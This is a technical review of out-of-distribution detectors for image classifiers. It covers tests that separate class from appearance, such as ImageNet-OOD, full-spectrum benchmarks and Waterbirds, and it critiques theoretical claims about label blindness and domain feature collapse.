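On resized LSUN, the energy score does slightly worse than a measure of smoothness, so its 94.2% is little evidence that it recognises new classes. On CIFAR-100, smoothness can't explain the energy score's 88.4%. The difference between the two columns doesn't measure the contribution of class, because two scores can rank the same pair of images correctly for different reasons.

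## Testing whether detectors respond to class or to appearance

A label-free baseline can show that two datasets are easy to tell apart by appearance, but a detector may not use that shortcut. To find out whether it does, researchers can change the class and the appearance of the images separately. For the classifier of cats and dogs, this gives the same four kinds of image as before:

| | Familiar appearance | Changed appearance |
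|---|---|---|
| Known class | Photograph of a dog | Sketch of a dog |
| New class | Photograph of a fox | Sketch of a fox |

If dogs are the known class, a detector of new classes should accept dogs and flag foxes, whether they appear in photographs or sketches. A benchmark built from separate datasets usually resembles a comparison of dog photographs with fox sketches, where class and appearance change together. The next table gives the AUROC of two imaginary detectors on this pairing and three others. One detector responds only to class and the other only to appearance.

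| Images to accept | Images to flag | Class detector | Appearance detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photographs | Fox sketches | 100% | 100% |
| Dog photographs | Fox photographs | 100% | 50% |
| Dog sketches | Fox sketches | 100% | 50% |
| Dog sketches | Fox photographs | 100% | 0% |

Comparing dog sketches with fox photographs is the hardest test, because judging by class and judging by appearance give opposite answers. A score below 50% on this test means the detector responded more to the change in appearance than to the new class.

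### Sketches of known classes against photographs of new ones

Yang and colleagues ran this test with nine detectors and 13 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k. Their new classes came from ImageNet-OOD, which they built from the same larger collection as ImageNet-1k so that the images would look similar. They presented the known classes in three altered forms: corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys (ImageNet-R), and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch). The table gives the average AUROC against ImageNet-OOD.

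| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
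| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

(Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's features with the direction of each class's weights, ignoring length. ASH-B discards most of a layer's activations and sets the rest to one value. ViM adds an extra logit that grows as an image's features leave the directions in which the training features mainly vary.)

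All nine detectors fell below 50% on renditions and sketches, meaning they usually scored a cartoon of a known object as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP, the oldest of them, did best on all three kinds of altered image.

A simple model can roughly separate the effects of class and appearance. Suppose a new class raises the OOD score by a, a change to a rendition raises it by b, and the scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The AUROC is then Φ(a/√2) for ordinary photographs and Φ((a − b)/√2) for renditions. MSP's figures give a ≈ 1.18 and b ≈ 1.25, so the two changes raise its score about equally. ViM's figures give a ≈ 1.18 and b ≈ 1.69, so it responds about as strongly as MSP to a new class but more strongly to the change in appearance.

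Some of these false alarms may be useful, since classifiers make more mistakes on sketches and low confidence can be a sign of those mistakes. But Yang and colleagues also found many false alarms among images that the classifier got right. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 75% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. MSP then wrongly flagged 18% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs, 42% of the renditions and 54% of the corrupted photographs. For ViM, the figures were 22%, 69% and 85%.

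### Comparing images at the same distance

A cartoon of a dog may differ more from the training photographs than an ImageNet-OOD photograph does. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the closest ImageNet-1k image, using features from a ResNet-50 trained without labels on PASS, a separate collection of photographs. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, with images at similar distances in the same group, and computed each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet-1k images. A new-class detector should have a high AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but not on ImageNet-R, because it should accept renditions of known classes.

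AUROC rose with distance for both datasets. At similar distances, though, the energy score, ViM and ReAct separated the renditions from ordinary photographs better than they separated the new classes. To check this, Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset:

AUROC = α + β × distance.

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on renditions and 75.5% to 77.9% on new classes. The two intervals also did not overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP.

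The intercept α describes an image at distance zero, so if the two lines have different slopes, the gap at realistic distances could be larger or smaller than the gap between the intercepts. The fitted lines are better evidence than the intercepts, and for energy and ViM their confidence bands did not overlap over the plotted range. The distances may also be biased, because the PASS network was trained to match altered copies of the same picture and so may understate changes in colour or sharpness. If it does, the "matched" renditions had changed more than the new-class photographs.

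### The zoomed ostrich

Yang and colleagues also changed a single photograph. It showed an ostrich, an ImageNet class, and a ResNet-50 classified it correctly with nearly 100% confidence. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD. They then zoomed in on the bird. The classifier still answered "ostrich" with 98% confidence, but the rankings changed:

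| Detector | Share of ImageNet-OOD ranked as less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

At a threshold that flags 75% of ImageNet-OOD, ViM and ReAct would flag the zoomed ostrich, while MSP and energy would accept it. The example holds the object, the photographer and the file fixed, which no comparison between datasets can do. But the researchers chose this single picture, so we can't tell from it how often a zoom has this effect.

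### Detectors on untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about any class, so Yang and colleagues argue that a good detector should score about 50% on it, whatever the test images. They ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s, using renditions, severely corrupted photographs and ImageNet-OOD as test images.

ImageNet-OOD scored about 50%, as hoped. Blurred photographs scored above 50%, so the detectors tended to flag them. Noisy photographs scored below 50%, so the detectors rated them as more familiar than ordinary ones. Two other untrained convolutional networks, a DenseNet-121 and a Wide ResNet-50, gave similar results, except with ViM on the DenseNet.

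The experiment shows that blur and noise can change an OOD score even when the network has learned nothing about classes. It also supports the claim that ImageNet-OOD looks like ImageNet-1k, at least in the simple respects that random features preserve. It is less clear that a departure from 50% is a fault, because Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and ViM all use statistics of the training images' features, which carry some information about the ID data even when the network is random.

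The experiment also doesn't explain what happens after training. Untrained networks tended to score renditions as in-distribution, whereas trained networks scored them as out-of-distribution. Because training reversed the effect, the trained detectors' response can't come from the architecture alone.

### Did newer detectors get better at finding new classes?

If newer detectors score higher because they respond to appearance, their advantage over MSP should shrink on a benchmark where appearance changes less. Yang and colleagues compared OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from outside ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD. MSP's average AUROC was 84.6% on OpenImage-O and 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

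| Detector | Gain over MSP on OpenImage-O | Gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Energy | 3.0 points | 0.1 points |
| ViM | 4.3 points | 0.0 points |
| ASH-B | 5.5 points | −0.3 points |
| Max-Cosine | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |

They describe 0.7 points as the largest gain on ImageNet-OOD, but their own results show a gain of 0.9 for Max-Cosine, the only detector here that kept most of its advantage. On a single ResNet-50, the gain from a version of ODIN without its image changes fell from 3.4 points to 1.2.

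They also looked at the images on which MSP and a newer detector disagreed most. ViM tended to flag images that looked like textures, and ASH-B tended to flag ones that looked like text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more of both. This suggests that the newer detectors respond to appearance, but the evidence is only a dozen extreme examples per dataset, and some text-like images, such as maps, could also differ in class.

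The main difficulty is that the two OOD datasets differ in more than appearance. ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, because WordNet's hierarchy of organisms was too unreliable. Many ImageNet-OOD classes are also closely related to ImageNet-1k classes. A food processor, for example, is a kitchen appliance like the microwave in ImageNet-1k. Newer detectors may simply be better at detecting distant classes than close ones.

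OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, reports that with one ResNet-50, ViM beat MSP by 7.5 points on the far group but lost to it by 3.9 on the near group. On NINCO, one of the near datasets, ViM trailed MSP by about 1.4 points. NINCO's images also come mostly from outside ImageNet, so if a new image source were enough to give ViM an advantage, ViM should have had one there. The distance between classes therefore probably explains part of the gain that ViM loses on ImageNet-OOD, although NINCO may also lack the texture-like pictures that ViM detects.

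Comparing altered known classes with ordinary new ones gives stronger evidence, since new classes being closer to the known ones can't explain why detectors flag cartoons of known objects. The shrinking gains would be equally convincing if someone collected the same new classes from both sources and found the same pattern.

### Transformers and vision-language models

All 13 classifiers in the *ImageNet-OOD* study were convolutional networks. Transformers might not respond to appearance in the same way, and detectors rank differently on them. In Zhang and colleagues' standard tests, the relative Mahalanobis detector had a near-OOD AUROC of 77.0% on a ResNet-50 and 80.1% on a vision transformer. ReAct and ASH, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, were no longer the best on the transformer. Those tests didn't vary class and appearance separately, so they don't show whether transformers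 have the same weakness.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test with the vision-language model CLIP. The ID images show 314 ImageNet classes in renditions, sketches, photographs that classifiers find difficult, and a newer set of ordinary photographs. The OOD images are original ImageNet photographs of the other 686 classes, so the test is close to comparing dog sketches with fox photographs.

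The largest logit scored 61.3%, energy 59.4% and ViM 64.7%. MCM, a common CLIP detector that applies softmax to an image's similarity to each class name, reached 66.3%. Almost all the detectors scored above 50%, which was not the case on the convolutional networks. CLIP may handle drawings better because it learned from a wide variety of captioned images. The newer photographs on the ID side also make the test easier, since they hardly change the appearance. MCM's FPR95 was still 80%, so CLIP doesn't remove the problem.

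The component-based method did better, with an AUROC of 79.6%. It uses a language model to list the parts of each object, such as a basket's body and handle, then looks for those parts and checks whether their arrangement matches the training images. This gives more weight to the object than to the style of the picture.

Another of their experiments replaced ordinary ImageNet photographs of 104 classes with ObjectNet photographs, which show everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The OOD images were still scenes, plants and textures. MCM's performance fell from 93.6% to 89.3%, as one would expect, but the largest logit's rose from 81.3% to 92.8%. A change in appearance can therefore make a benchmark easier or harder, depending on the detector and on what the OOD images look like.

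### Counting altered images as known

Full-spectrum evaluation adds altered images of known classes, such as a sketch of a dog, to the in-distribution side of an ordinary benchmark. A detector scores lower if it flags these images as out-of-distribution.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced the idea, includes a benchmark for networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The ordinary version uses 10,000 MNIST digits as ID test data. The full-spectrum version adds 26,032 house-number images from SVHN and 9,298 handwritten postal digits from USPS. These images also show the digits 0 to 9, so they add no new classes. NotMNIST, one of the OOD sets, contains letters in a format similar to MNIST's.

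| OOD dataset | MSP, ordinary test | MSP, full-spectrum | Energy, ordinary test | Energy, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST | 88.8% | 32.5% | 99.7% | 25.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 39.7% | 99.9% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 52.2% | 99.9% | 51.0% |

About 78% of the images on the ID side are now altered digits. If every image counts equally, the energy score's result on NotMNIST is a weighted average:

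0.22 × 99.7% + 0.78 × A ≈ 25.5%,

where A is its AUROC on the altered digits alone. This gives A ≈ 4%. In about 96% of pairs, the energy score considered a house number or postal digit more foreign than a letter.

The same paper tested a detector that uses only the average and spread of the activations in the network's first layer. These statistics mostly describe an image's style. The detector scored at least 99.7% on every OOD dataset in the ordinary benchmark, so a near-perfect score there is possible with hardly any information about what the images show.

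Its proposed remedy, SEM, uses this style score as a correction. If x stands for all of an image's features and xₙ for its style features, the score is

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ).

SEM resembles the correction for image complexity by Serrà and colleagues, which also subtracts a measure that contains little information about the classes. SEM assumes that style and content vary independently. On the full-spectrum digits test, it raised the AUROC on NotMNIST to 96.7%.

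Cancelling style makes detection worse when style is informative. In another of the paper's benchmarks, a network learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and detectors had to accept X-rays from two other sources. SEM scored 99.5% on CT scans, compared with 11.3% for MSP. But SEM scored only 52.5% on CIFAR-10, so it could barely tell chest X-rays from small colour photographs of subjects such as cats and trucks.

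### The drop on ImageNet

OpenOOD v1.5 applied full-spectrum evaluation to ImageNet-1k, with corrupted photographs and renditions among the altered images. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. Zhang and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Detector | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
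| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

(GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class.)

MOS, which sorts ImageNet's classes into groups, had the smallest drop in the near group, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It scored lower than MSP without the altered images but higher with them, so adding altered images can change which method looks better.

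Training the classifier with AugMix, which mixes differently altered copies of each photograph, also helped. SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD score rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the study, though its far-OOD score hardly changed. MSP's full-spectrum near-OOD score rose only to 63.1%. AugMix also raised classification accuracy on the combined ordinary and altered ID images from 54.4% to 57.5%.

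These drops are hard to compare between benchmarks because they depend on how many altered images the evaluators add and how severe the alterations are. Full-spectrum evaluation also alters only the ID images. A detector that flags anything unusual loses points on the sketches of dogs, but it can still gain points if the foxes come from a dataset that also looks unusual.

### Altering the new classes too

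*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tests all four combinations of known or new class and ordinary or changed appearance. Its first benchmark, ImageNet-X, divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 new ones, placing closely related classes on opposite sides where possible, so that the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees is new. ImageNet-FS-X adds corrupted photographs, renditions and newly collected photographs of both known and new classes. About half the images on each side come from these added sets, so recognising that an image is a drawing no longer helps a detector tell new classes from known ones.

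They tested nine CLIP detectors. Some used only class names, while others also learned from up to 16 images per known class.

| Detector | Ordinary separate datasets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 81.0% | 75.1% |

All nine detectors scored 3.7 to 7.3 points lower on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X. Their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

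These drops look mild next to those in OpenOOD, but a balanced design hides much of a detector's response to appearance. In the simple model from earlier, with half the images altered on each side, the AUROC is

½ Φ(a/√2) + ¼ Φ((a + b)/√2) + ¼ Φ((a − b)/√2).

The second term comes from pairs in which only the new-class image is altered, which helps the detector, and the third from pairs in which only the known-class image is altered, which hurts it. With ViM's values of a and b, the AUROC falls from about 80% to 73%, so a detector that responds more to a change of style than to a change of class would lose only about six points. The CLIP detectors' drops could come from a response of that strength, but they could also arise because CLIP has more trouble recognising altered objects of any class.

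Noda and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on a few ID images lose more performance when appearance is altered, because they learn the style of those images. Their results support this only weakly. The average drop was 5.9 points for these detectors and 5.3 for the others, and CLIPN-A, which wasn't trained on ID images, had the largest drop.

More strikingly, NegLabel beat MCM by 4.3 points on the separate datasets but lost to it by 2.2 on ImageNet-X, where the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images come from the same source. This reversal resembles the lost gains on ImageNet-OOD and has the same two explanations. NegLabel compares each image with the names of many extra classes, which may help with distant classes such as textures but not with similar ones such as two breeds of dog.

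Their third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses changes that occur in practice. In the wildlife part, the known and new classes are animals photographed by automatic cameras, and the altered images come from cameras in other locations. In the satellite part, the classes are kinds of building or land use, and the altered images come from other years. The nine detectors scored between 57.6% and 78.7% on wildlife and between 51.4% and 56.4% on satellite images. NegPrompt, the best on ImageNet-X, came last on wildlife.

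The near-chance satellite scores are weak evidence about sensitivity to appearance. CLIP without extra training classified only 20% to 23% of the known satellite images correctly, so it had little class information to use. Noda and colleagues also don't report detection scores for the ordinary images alone, so their results don't show how much the new cameras or years contributed.

### New classes in familiar settings

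The wildlife test also counts frames with no animal as a new class. An empty frame can show the same trees from the same camera as a frame with a deer. A detector that relies on the setting will accept the empty frame, which is the opposite of its mistake in rejecting a sketch of a dog.

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li divide an image's features into invariant features, which determine its class, and environmental features, which don't. They call an out-of-distribution (OOD) image spurious if it has environmental features from the training data but the invariant features of a new class. A non-spurious OOD image has neither the environmental nor the invariant features of the training data.

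Their main test uses Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The experimenters control r, the share of each kind of bird that appears on its usual background. At r = 0.5 the background says nothing about the class, while at r = 0.9 it is right 90% of the time. The spurious OOD images are land and water scenes without the birds. Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks and used the energy score, with these FPR95 results:

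| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN scenes | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN scenes | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN house numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The detector accepted most of the land and water scenes at every value of r. The networks also tended to classify them by background, labeling 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. Results for the land and water scenes varied by 12 or 13 points between runs, so the small difference between r = 0.7 and r = 0.9 means little.

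The most surprising result is at r = 0.5, where the detector still accepted 60% of the empty scenes although the background was useless for classifying the birds. A detector can apparently fail on familiar backgrounds even when the classifier had no reason to rely on them.

At r = 0.7, a Mahalanobis detector accepted an average of 0.8% of the iSUN, LSUN and SVHN images but 69.4% of the land and water scenes. Testing it only on the three separate datasets would have missed this failure.

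Ming and colleagues found the same weakness in a test with portraits. The classifier was trained to distinguish grey hair from other hair, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. The spurious OOD images showed bald men. The energy score accepted 71.3% of them as in-distribution, compared with 5.6% of the SVHN images, and the classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

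### Later methods on the same test

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran 12 post-hoc detectors on five tests of this kind. Their own detector, SPROD, works as follows:

1. Average the features of each class's training images to get a prototype, and classify every training image by the nearest prototype.
2. Split each class into the images that this gets right and the images that it confuses with each other class. A waterbird on land, for example, may end up among the errors.
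3. Give each group its own prototype, reassign the class's images to the nearest of these, and recompute the averages.
4. Score a new image by its distance to the closest prototype.

The common combinations of object and background therefore no longer dominate a class's prototype. The table gives AUROC for SPROD and four older detectors.

| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | ViM | SPROD |
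|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, empty scenes | 62.3% | 90.2% | 98.6% | 79.6% | 98.8% |
| Portraits, bald men | 46.0% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Cars, scenes without the car | 38.5% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 60.7% | 97.4% |
| Animals, held-out species | 79.7% | 62.9% | 79.7% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet, misleading objects only | 83.1% | 58.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

Waterbirds now looks almost solved, even for the plain nearest-neighbour detector. CLIP detectors that use only class names also exceed 98% on it. But an empty lake contains no bird, so a network that recognises birds can easily reject it. The animals test shows real animals of unknown species against the same kinds of background, like a fox photographed where the dogs usually are. SPROD led MSP on that test by only 2.4 points. The ImageNet test uses photographs of things like bird feeders, which classifiers mistake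 for the birds that usually visit them. Mahalanobis did well on Waterbirds but was the worst of the five detectors in the table on both the animals and ImageNet tests.

The network's training matters as much as the detector. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for detectors that use features. This may explain why results under the same name differ so much:

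| Study | Network | MSP on Waterbirds | Mahalanobis on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | ResNet-50 without fine-tuning | 62.3% | 90.2% |
| Regmi | ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds | 77.2% | 73.8% |

The last row comes from *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026), which tries to train the network to ignore the background. The method computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel, and adds a multiple of that gradient to the image. The pixels that most affect the logit change most, which garbles the bird and leaves the lake mostly intact. The garbled images then serve as training outliers, as in Outlier Exposure. Since each one shares its background with the original image, the network can't use the background to tell them apart.

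A network might learn to spot the pattern that the garbling adds, as happened when Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers from noise. But the test scenes contain no such pattern, and Regmi reports that the method cut FPR95 on them by about 59% compared with the best of 30 other methods. On the bald men, the reduction was about 15%.

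## Why a detector can score well without information about the labels

The networks in the Waterbirds tests were trained with labels. Other detectors use networks trained without labels, such as SimCLR, and these networks may keep nothing that distinguishes the classes. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this label blindness. They argue that a label-blind detector must fail on new classes that otherwise look like the known ones, although it may score almost 100% when the OOD images come from another dataset.

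### Information, measured in bits

The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about a label y, in bits. Four equally likely labels have an entropy of two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The mutual information I(x; y) is the amount of that uncertainty that disappears once we know x:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y|x).

I(x; y) is two bits when x completely determines the label and zero when x and y are independent, in which case no method can use x to predict y better than guessing.

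A network turns an image x into a list of features z, its representation. The information bottleneck is a theory of what a good representation keeps, namely everything useful for the task and as little else as possible. A representation is sufficient for a task y if I(x; y | z) = 0, which means that anyone who has z would learn nothing more about y from the image itself. The complete image is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone doesn't make a network discard anything. The pressure to discard comes from the loss

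L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

The first term penalizes each bit of information that z keeps about the image. The second rewards each bit that z keeps about the task, and β sets the size of that reward.

Training without labels requires a substitute task, such as matching altered copies of the same image, as SimCLR does, or predicting how far an image has been rotated.

### The argument for label blindness

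Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The surrogate task y₁ depends only on x₁, and the labels y₂ that define the ID set depend only on x₂. In a collection of portraits, x₁ could be the person's identity and x₂ the facial expression. The network learns to recognise people, but the detector is supposed to flag new expressions.

Under Theorem 3.1, any sufficient representation that minimises the loss has I(x₂; z) = 0. Yang, Yu and Desell prove this by ruling out the alternatives one at a time, but there is a shorter route:

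1. Every sufficient representation has the same information about y₁, so the second term of the loss is the same for all of them. Only I(x; z) differs.
2. The proof assumes that the image completely determines z. In that case I(x; z) = H(z), the size of the representation in bits.
3. A sufficient z determines y₁, so H(z) = H(y₁) + H(z|y₁). This is smallest when the last term is zero, which means that z contains nothing except y₁.
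4. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, and x₁ is independent of x₂, z has no information about x₂.

By Lemma 3.2, restricting the training set to the ID labels teaches the network nothing about those labels. For example, if identity and expression are independent in a collection of portraits, a subset containing only happy, sad and angry faces shows the same people, in the same proportions, as the full collection.

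Corollary 3.3 combines the two results to show that a network that minimises the loss on ID images alone still has I(x₂; z) = 0 and therefore I(y₂; z) = 0. An OOD score computed from z can't contain information that z lacks, so it can't separate the ID labels from the others, whichever expressions make up the ID set.

Label blindness depends on which labels matter. An entry system that must flag unknown people would work very well with the same representation. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that no single method that doesn't use labels can work for every choice of labels.

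### Two faces and a truck

In this invented example, the representation keeps only identity, and smiling is the known expression. The detector scores each image by its distance from the training images. Ben's face is a little less typical than Ana's, so his score is higher.

| Image | Role in the test | What the representation keeps | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana smiling | ID | Ana | 0.2 |
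| Ben smiling | ID | Ben | 0.5 |
| Ana surprised | OOD | Ana | 0.2 |
| Ben surprised | OOD | Ben | 0.5 |
| A truck | OOD | Neither person | 3.0 |

Of the four pairs of a smiling face and a surprised one, one is in the right order, one is in the wrong order, and two are ties, which each count as half, so the AUROC is 2/4, or 50%. Against the truck, both pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 100%.

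The theorem doesn't guarantee the second result, since a network could also give a truck the same features as Ana. But real networks can behave like this one. With SimCLR features and a nearest-neighbour score, Yang, Yu and Desell measured an OOD detection AUROC of 52.0% on held-out facial expressions and 99.7% on CIFAR-10 images.

### When a little information remains

Real features rarely have exactly zero information about the labels. For the approximate case, Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can predict y from x:

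H_b(e) + P(e) log(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(x; y).

P(e) is the probability of a wrong answer, H_b(e) is the entropy of being right or wrong, and |Y| is the number of possible labels. With four equally likely labels and no information, the right-hand side is two bits. The left-hand side reaches two bits only when P(e) = 75%, so the error rate must equal that of blind guessing.

The table gives the lowest error that the inequality allows for each of two tasks. The first is choosing the right label out of four, and the second is deciding whether an image's class is known or new when half the images are of each kind.

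| Information about the answer | Naming one of four labels | Known or new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 bits | 58% | 32% |
| 0.5 bits | 35% | 11% |
| 1 bit | 19% | 0% |

The lower limit on the error rate falls quickly as the information increases. A tenth of a bit already allows an error rate of 32% on the known-or-new question, so the inequality guarantees poor detection only when the information is very close to zero. The limit also describes only the best possible result, and a detector that uses its information poorly can do much worse.

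### How well the assumptions hold

Even for SimCLR on portraits, the surrogate task is probably not exactly independent of expression. The network has to match two copies of the same photograph, and both show the same expression, so a smile helps to tell that photograph from others. The network may still learn little about smiles if faces, hair and lighting are enough to match the copies.

Exact compression is a stronger assumption. The theorem describes the best representation under the bottleneck loss, but SimCLR doesn't minimise that loss directly, and a large network can retain details its task doesn't require. Yang, Yu and Desell rely on a 2017 paper by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby for the claim that deep networks generally compress in this way. That claim is disputed, partly because compression is hard to measure. If a network gives every training image a different list of features, those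 features still identify the image exactly, and I(x; z) hasn't fallen. It falls only if we round the features first, by an amount that depends on how coarsely we round.

Corollary 3.3 also needs the assumption that a network that ignores expression in its training images will go on ignoring it when it meets an expression it has never seen. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from minimising the loss, which is measured on ID images only. A network that ignores the differences between happy, sad and angry faces could still react to the open mouth of a surprised one without changing its training loss.

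The result describes one way a detector can fail, but "guaranteed" is too strong a word for real networks. The near-chance score on faces fits the theory but doesn't prove that the features lack the information. Balachandran found that detectors often fail to use information that the features contain. Training a classifier to name expressions from the SimCLR features would be a more direct test.

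Broad pretraining may also make label blindness less common. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the frozen features of modern pretrained models have enough structure for strong detection without labels. This is compatible with the theorem, since a model trained on highly varied data may need so many features for its task that few labels are independent of all of them.

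### Will a detector always meet new classes that resemble the known ones?

Label blindness does the most harm when new classes share most of their content with the known ones. Yang, Yu and Desell present Theorem 4.1 as proof that this risk is unavoidable. They claim that when a finite training set is drawn at random from data with at least two labels, the next random input always has a probability above zero of having a label missing from that set.

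The proof relies on the fact that a finite random sample could contain only one label and miss the others. But many samples include every label. A thousand coin tosses, for example, will almost certainly include both heads and tails, and after that no toss can give a new result.

The claim is correct if we make it before drawing the sample. If label i has frequency pᵢ and the sample has n inputs, the probability that the next input has a missing label is

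Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

A label with a frequency of 0.001 is absent from 1,000 random draws about 37% of the time, and from 5,000 draws about 0.7% of the time. The probability that 1,000 draws miss this label and the next input has it is 0.001 × 0.37, or about 1 in 2,700.

The theorem is also only about missing labels, and doesn't show that images with those labels would look like the known ones. A better argument in the same paper is that real datasets aren't random samples across time. A dataset of diseases collected today can't include a disease that first appears next year, and the new disease may well affect the same organ and be imaged on the same scanner. Yang, Yu and Desell accept that the risk is negligible for some sets of classes, such as the aircraft of the Second World War.

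### When training with labels discards everything else

A classifier trained with labels can have the opposite problem and fail to flag images that are obviously unlike its training data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies "single-domain" datasets, in which every image is of the same general type, such as satellite photographs or microscope images of colon tissue.

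The paper divides an image into class features, which determine its label, and domain features, which show what type of image it is. Every image in the colon dataset is a microscope image, so that fact never helps the classifier choose between classes. If we treat the class label as the task, the reasoning of Theorem 3.1 applies again, and the smallest sufficient representation has no information about the domain features. The paper calls this domain feature collapse. Its example is a model that classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignores the purple.

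The gap between training images and new ones is wider here. If every training image is a microscope image, the type of image has zero entropy in the training set, so its mutual information with any representation is zero, even if the network discards nothing. The theorem therefore can't establish how the network will treat a photograph of a street sign.

A follow-up from the same group, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, partly fills this gap with a linear model:

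1. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each image be x = y·a + s, where a is the direction that separates the classes and s is unrelated to the label.
2. The network computes features z = Ax. Training penalises large entries in A, as the weight decay used for most networks does.
3. Responding to directions other than a increases the penalty without reducing classification errors, so the best A ignores them.
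4. If a foreign image differs from the training images by δ, and δ lies entirely in those other directions, then Aδ ≈ 0. The foreign image gets nearly the same features as a familiar one.

This explains how a network could ignore a difference it never saw in training. However, the explanation depends on the penalty, and deep networks aren't linear.

### The Domain Bench results

To test the idea, *Domain Feature Collapse* introduces Domain Bench, a set of 11 single-domain datasets that includes images of butterflies, playing cards, leaf diseases, yoga poses, food and satellite views. In each run, the experimenters held out a random third of the classes and trained on the rest. They tested the detectors on the held-out classes and on images from eight other datasets, including MNIST, SVHN, Textures and chest X-rays.

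The table gives averages for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, excluding the Rock dataset as the paper does. The last row uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a large and varied image collection and given no further training.

| Detector | Held-out classes, AUROC | Other datasets, AUROC | Other datasets, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 78.0% | 87.6% | 41.4% |
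| ReAct | 74.4% | 84.9% | 47.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 91.1% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.4% | 94.4% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen DINOv2 | 65.1% | 99.6% | 0.9% |

(*Beyond the Class Subspace* uses the version of FPR95 that treats OOD as the positive class. Both papers follow OpenOOD's evaluation procedure, so the figures above probably use that version too.)

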